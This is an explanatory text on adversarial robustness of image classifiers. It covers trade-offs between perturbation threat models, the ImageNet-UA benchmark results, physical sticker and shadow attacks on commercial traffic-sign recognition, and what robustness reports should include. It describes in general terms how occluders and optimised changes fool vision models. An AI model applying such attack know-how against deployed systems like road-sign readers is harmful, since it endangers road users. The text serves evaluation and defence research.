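A model that scores high on one threat set may score low on another because resisting the two sets of attacks requires it to rely on different features. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in a simple example.

A classifier has to determine whether an input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class in, say, 95% of cases. There are also d independent weak features, each a random number with a mean of η times the class and a standard deviation of 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature barely helps predict the class. But for class +1, the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

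L∞ noise of 2η, or 0.04 per feature, moves the mean of every weak feature from +0.02 to −0.02. Their sum then gives the wrong class 97.7% of the time, while the strong feature hardly moves. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can't do this, because spreading the budget over the weak features changes their sum by only 2. But the same budget can move the strong feature from +1 to −1.

Using all the features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a classifier receives an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features have a mean of −0.02. The input could be from class +1, with an L∞ attack on the weak features, or from class −1, with an L1 attack on the strong feature. Both attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so the classifier can't distinguish the two cases. Its error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same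 answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, N is 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier can resist rotations and shifts by ignoring those positions and relying on the weak features, but then L∞ noise fools it. If it relies on the strong feature, the attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as N grows.

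Real images also contain features between these extremes, and Tramèr and Boneh say their example is much simpler than real data. The conflict was smaller in their experiments, where they trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on whichever of several attacks did the most damage to each image. Against any one attack, these networks usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than a network trained against that attack alone.

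An MNIST network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ noise seemed robust under gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% once Tramèr and Boneh added gradient-free ones. Training against L∞ noise had made its gradients useless for finding the other kinds of noise. The true figures for some of their other networks may be lower than the published ones. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that Tramèr and Boneh do not mention restarting the attacks from new random points.

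Training against one kind of attack does not always make a model less robust to another. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, training against pixel noise reduced robustness to rotations and shifts on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues found that training with rectangles even improved resistance to pixel noise on road signs.

When an attacker can choose between several kinds of change, the average score overstates robustness. Suppose that 60 of 100 images survive pixel noise and 60 survive rotation. The average is 60%, but the number that survive both could be anywhere from 20 to 60. Combining both changes in one image can lower that number further. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for an example linear classifier, a mixture of weaker L∞ noise and a smaller rotation can be stronger than either attack at full strength. Neural networks trained on real images showed the same effect. Mixing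 different kinds of Lp noise gave no such advantage. This matters for scene attacks because an attacker can put a sticker on a sign and also wait for bad light.

### Attacks that did not appear in training

Kaufmann and colleagues measured how well robustness carries over to new attacks. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, contains 19 attacks that change images in ways other than ordinary pixel noise, and the main score is the average accuracy under eight of them. Defenders are not allowed to train on these attacks. Each attack has adjustable numbers, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, which PGD optimises within a bound.

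The table gives accuracies for three networks. The random version of each attack makes the same kind of change without optimisation, and Kaufmann and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images. The ConvNeXt is a convolutional network trained against L∞ noise.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50, random version | ResNet-50, optimised | ConvNeXt, optimised | DINOv2, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured polygons | 6.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 46.2% |
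| Striped noise that covers parts of the image | 47.7% | 0.9% | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| Snow | 74.8% | 0.1% | 30.2% | 14.2% |
| Warping | 62.8% | 4.4% | 23.8% | 42.6% |
| Wood grain | 55.7% | 6.3% | 47.9% | 39.7% |
| JPEG compression | 74.3% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 14.3% |
| Coarse pixels | 74.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Shifted colour bars | 55.8% | 0.4% | 12.9% | 17.7% |
| Average | 56.4% | 1.6% | 22.3% | 27.7% |

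Under ordinary L∞ noise, ConvNeXt scored 58.0%, while DINOv2 scored 15.3% with PGD and zero with the stronger attacks. DINOv2 scored higher on the new attacks, so a leaderboard for L∞ noise would rank the two networks in the opposite order. ConvNeXt kept much of its robustness against changes that resemble noise, such as wood grain and JPEG compression, but very little against coloured polygons, which cover parts of the picture. STROKE had likewise succeeded against two noise-trained networks on every image.

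DINOv2 is a larger model trained on far more data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. ResNet-50 allows a fairer comparison. Its average rose from 1.6% with standard training to 10.0% with training against L∞ noise and 13.9% with training against L2 noise. Training against pixel noise helps a little against unfamiliar attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about 20 points.

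DINOv2's lead of 5.4 points is also uncertain. The scores come from PGD, which overstated the model's robustness to L∞ noise by 15 points. Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat the other attacks with a stronger search. If an attacker could choose the worst of the eight changes for each image, accuracy would be at most 2.5% for ConvNeXt and 14.2% for DINOv2.

Comparing the random and optimised versions of each attack helps to explain the errors. ResNet-50's accuracy is 74.1% with random coarse pixels and 0.3% with optimised ones, so nearly all the damage comes from the search. Random polygons already reduce accuracy to 6.3%, and optimising them lowers it only a little further, to 0.0%. The optimised scores alone are nearly identical and don't show that the two attacks cause errors for different reasons.

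Gradients worked well in this benchmark. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.1% after 1,000 random guesses per image and 7.2% after the gradient search. The result for rotated photographs was the reverse, probably because a snow attack has far more adjustable values than a rotation. But Kaufmann and colleagues also chose attacks that suit gradients and avoided slow searches. The polygon attack optimises the colours of randomly placed shapes, not their positions. Another attack puts grey bars across the picture and optimises only the pixels inside them. None of the 19 attacks searches for the best place to put an occluder, turns the object, moves the camera or adds another object.

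People could still recognise most of the attacked images. In a multiple-choice test with four raters per image, the majority was right on 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was noticeably lower only for the shifted colour bars, with 80.2% correct and 16.0% marked as corrupted or ambiguous.

A much larger study, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), covers an even narrower range of changes. The researchers adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets in several ways, which gave 1,440 models. All the training used L∞ noise of up to 4/255. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on unaltered images, under L∞, L2 and L1 noise, and under 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. On two of the datasets, the best model was more than 80% accurate in all five tests.

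Models that ranked highly in one test tended to rank highly in the others, with an average correlation of about 0.80 (0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones). However, two rankings can agree perfectly even if every model scores about 80% in one test and 10% in the other. One of the five tests uses unaltered images and another uses the type of noise used in training, so only three measure robustness to something new.

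The study includes no occlusion by an object and no change of viewpoint, lighting direction or scene. Its noise bounds also exclude the small grey card from the earlier example, because the card's L1 norm is 3,009 × 0.3, or about 903, and the bound is 75. A single thin stroke that changes 144 colour values by 0.3 each has an L1 norm of 43, which is within the bound, but 21 such strokes together exceed it. High scores in these tests are good evidence of robustness to noise and blur but little evidence about whether a sticker would fool the model.

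### The dispute over small-norm threat sets

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers need undetectable changes, and one of the clearest real cases supports them. Kaufmann and colleagues mention online advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. The ads have to stay readable, but the changes can be noticeable.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit on the attacker's changes. The defender's model has to tell birds from bicycles and may decline to answer when unsure. An attacker may submit any picture that human judges agree is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and wins if the model confidently gives the wrong answer. These rules cover occlusion, odd viewpoints and edited scenes, but each result depends on people's judgements. The contest also doesn't measure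 how often a model would fail, since one mistake defeats the model.

Researchers have good practical reasons to keep using small norms. Two laboratories that test the same model at the same bound can compare their results directly, and they don't need human judges to check the labels, because such faint noise preserves them. Proofs and attacks are also most developed for small norms, which makes this a good setting for testing whether a defence works at all.

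Their claim that failing such a test is informative needs more care. If a threat set contains the small ball, a model that fails in the ball also fails in the larger set. This applies to an attacker who can replace every pixel in a file, but not to one with a sticker, who cannot add noise to the whole image. Failing against noise therefore does not prove that a model fails against stickers. DINOv2 lost all its accuracy under L∞ noise but still classified 46.2% of the images with coloured polygons correctly. Failing does show that the model relies on details that people ignore, which is a reason to distrust it and look for other weaknesses. Passing proves even less about stickers, as ConvNeXt's 2.5% accuracy on polygons suggests.

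A robustness score for one norm also doesn't show which of the changes allowed by that norm an attack needs. An L1 score by itself, for example, doesn't show whether the attack needed a few bright dots or worked just as well with a faint pattern spread over many pixels. In 18 tests on standard networks, Shirian and colleagues found caps of at most 32/255 per colour value that preserved a median of 97% of the L1 attacks' success while reducing the largest single change by a median of 80%.

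Replacing the small ball of allowed pixel changes with a more realistic set of attacks may make results less reliable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a decade of research has made slow progress even on small pixel changes, often because of poor evaluation. They say that research has since moved to large language models, where the problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Attacks that edit an image by written instruction have the same difficulty, because the set of possible instructions has no natural bound and someone has to decide whether the picture still shows the same object.

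The best way to resolve the dispute is to use both kinds of test for different purposes. Tests that limit attacks to small norms are suitable for checking whether a defence or an attack works as claimed. Decisions about a road-sign reader should be based on tests with stickers, shadows and bad viewpoints, even if the limits of those tests are less precisely defined.

Neither kind of test normally counts the opposite failure, in which the model's answer stays the same although the object is no longer recognisable. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, used gradients to find large changes to images that do not change a classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, the changes had an L2 norm of 16, or about 0.29 per colour value. The attacked network still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence, while a separately trained network labelled 48.5% of the images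 correctly. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The size of the gap between the model and people is uncertain, because the second network is a poor substitute for people and the human test had only five participants.

Occlusion can cause the same problem without any optimisation. If a card hides an entire bus and the classifier still outputs "bus" because of the visible bus lane, a robustness test records a success. The classifier would probably give the same output for an empty lane.

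### A model inside a complete system

Most published scores come from tests in which a model receives one image and returns one answer, but a car takes many images of the same sign and may compare them with each other or with a stored map.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks from earlier academic work against the sign recognition systems in commercial vehicles. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of one system, but this did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the earlier work had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign and its location in memory after the camera loses it.

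Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, and a sticker hides the sign from the detector in each picture with a probability of 90%. If one detection is enough to store the sign in such a memory, the attack has to work in all 30 pictures. If the pictures are independent, the chance of that is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But the memory helps an attacker who wants the system to detect a sign that isn't there. Even if the false sign is detected in each picture with a probability of only 10%, the chance of at least one detection is about 96%. Successive pictures are very similar, so real results would be less extreme, but a success rate for single images can still greatly overstate or understate an attack's success against the whole system.

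The memory would not help against every attack that makes the system misread a sign. Zhong and colleagues used cardboard to cast a shadow on a sign, and the classifier misread it in every frame. There was therefore no correct reading to remember, although a complete system might have taken the speed limit from a map.

Other components can make a system less robust than its model. In Theau and Ducoffe's runway experiment, a geometric solver turned errors in the predicted corners into errors of hundreds of metres in the aircraft's position. A model's robust accuracy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for the system that contains it. Certificates have the same restriction. For example, PatchCleanser's proof covers a classifier only when it is used with PatchCleanser's masks.

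### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a robustness score only if the report gives five things:

- The exact threat set. For an occluder, this means its size, shape, colours, number and permitted positions. A limit on coverage should hold for every image and not only on average, as it did for STROKE.
- The search budget, with the number of queries, the number of restarts and the attacker's access to the model. Accuracy at several budgets is better than at one, because a curve that is still falling at the last budget shows that the upper limit is loose.
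- A random baseline from the same threat set, both for one random change and for the worst of as many random changes as the attack had queries.
- A human check of the successful images, mixed with unattacked ones so that the judges do not know which are which.
- The certified accuracy for the same threat set and the same system, or a statement that there is no certificate.

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. When a card covers 2% of the image, the classifier gets 76 right with the card at one random position, 58 at the worst of 1,000 random positions, and 50 after a guided search with 1,000 queries. The guided search therefore causes 30 more errors, but 1,000 random placements would have caused about 22 without any guidance.

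People then find that in 6 of the 30 broken photographs the card hides the object completely. That leaves 24 failures and an accuracy under attack of 56%. If a certificate covers 35 photographs, the true robust accuracy for this card is between 35% and 56%. The evaluator should rerun the search on those 6 photographs, excluding the rejected positions, because the card may still cause an error in a position that leaves the object visible.
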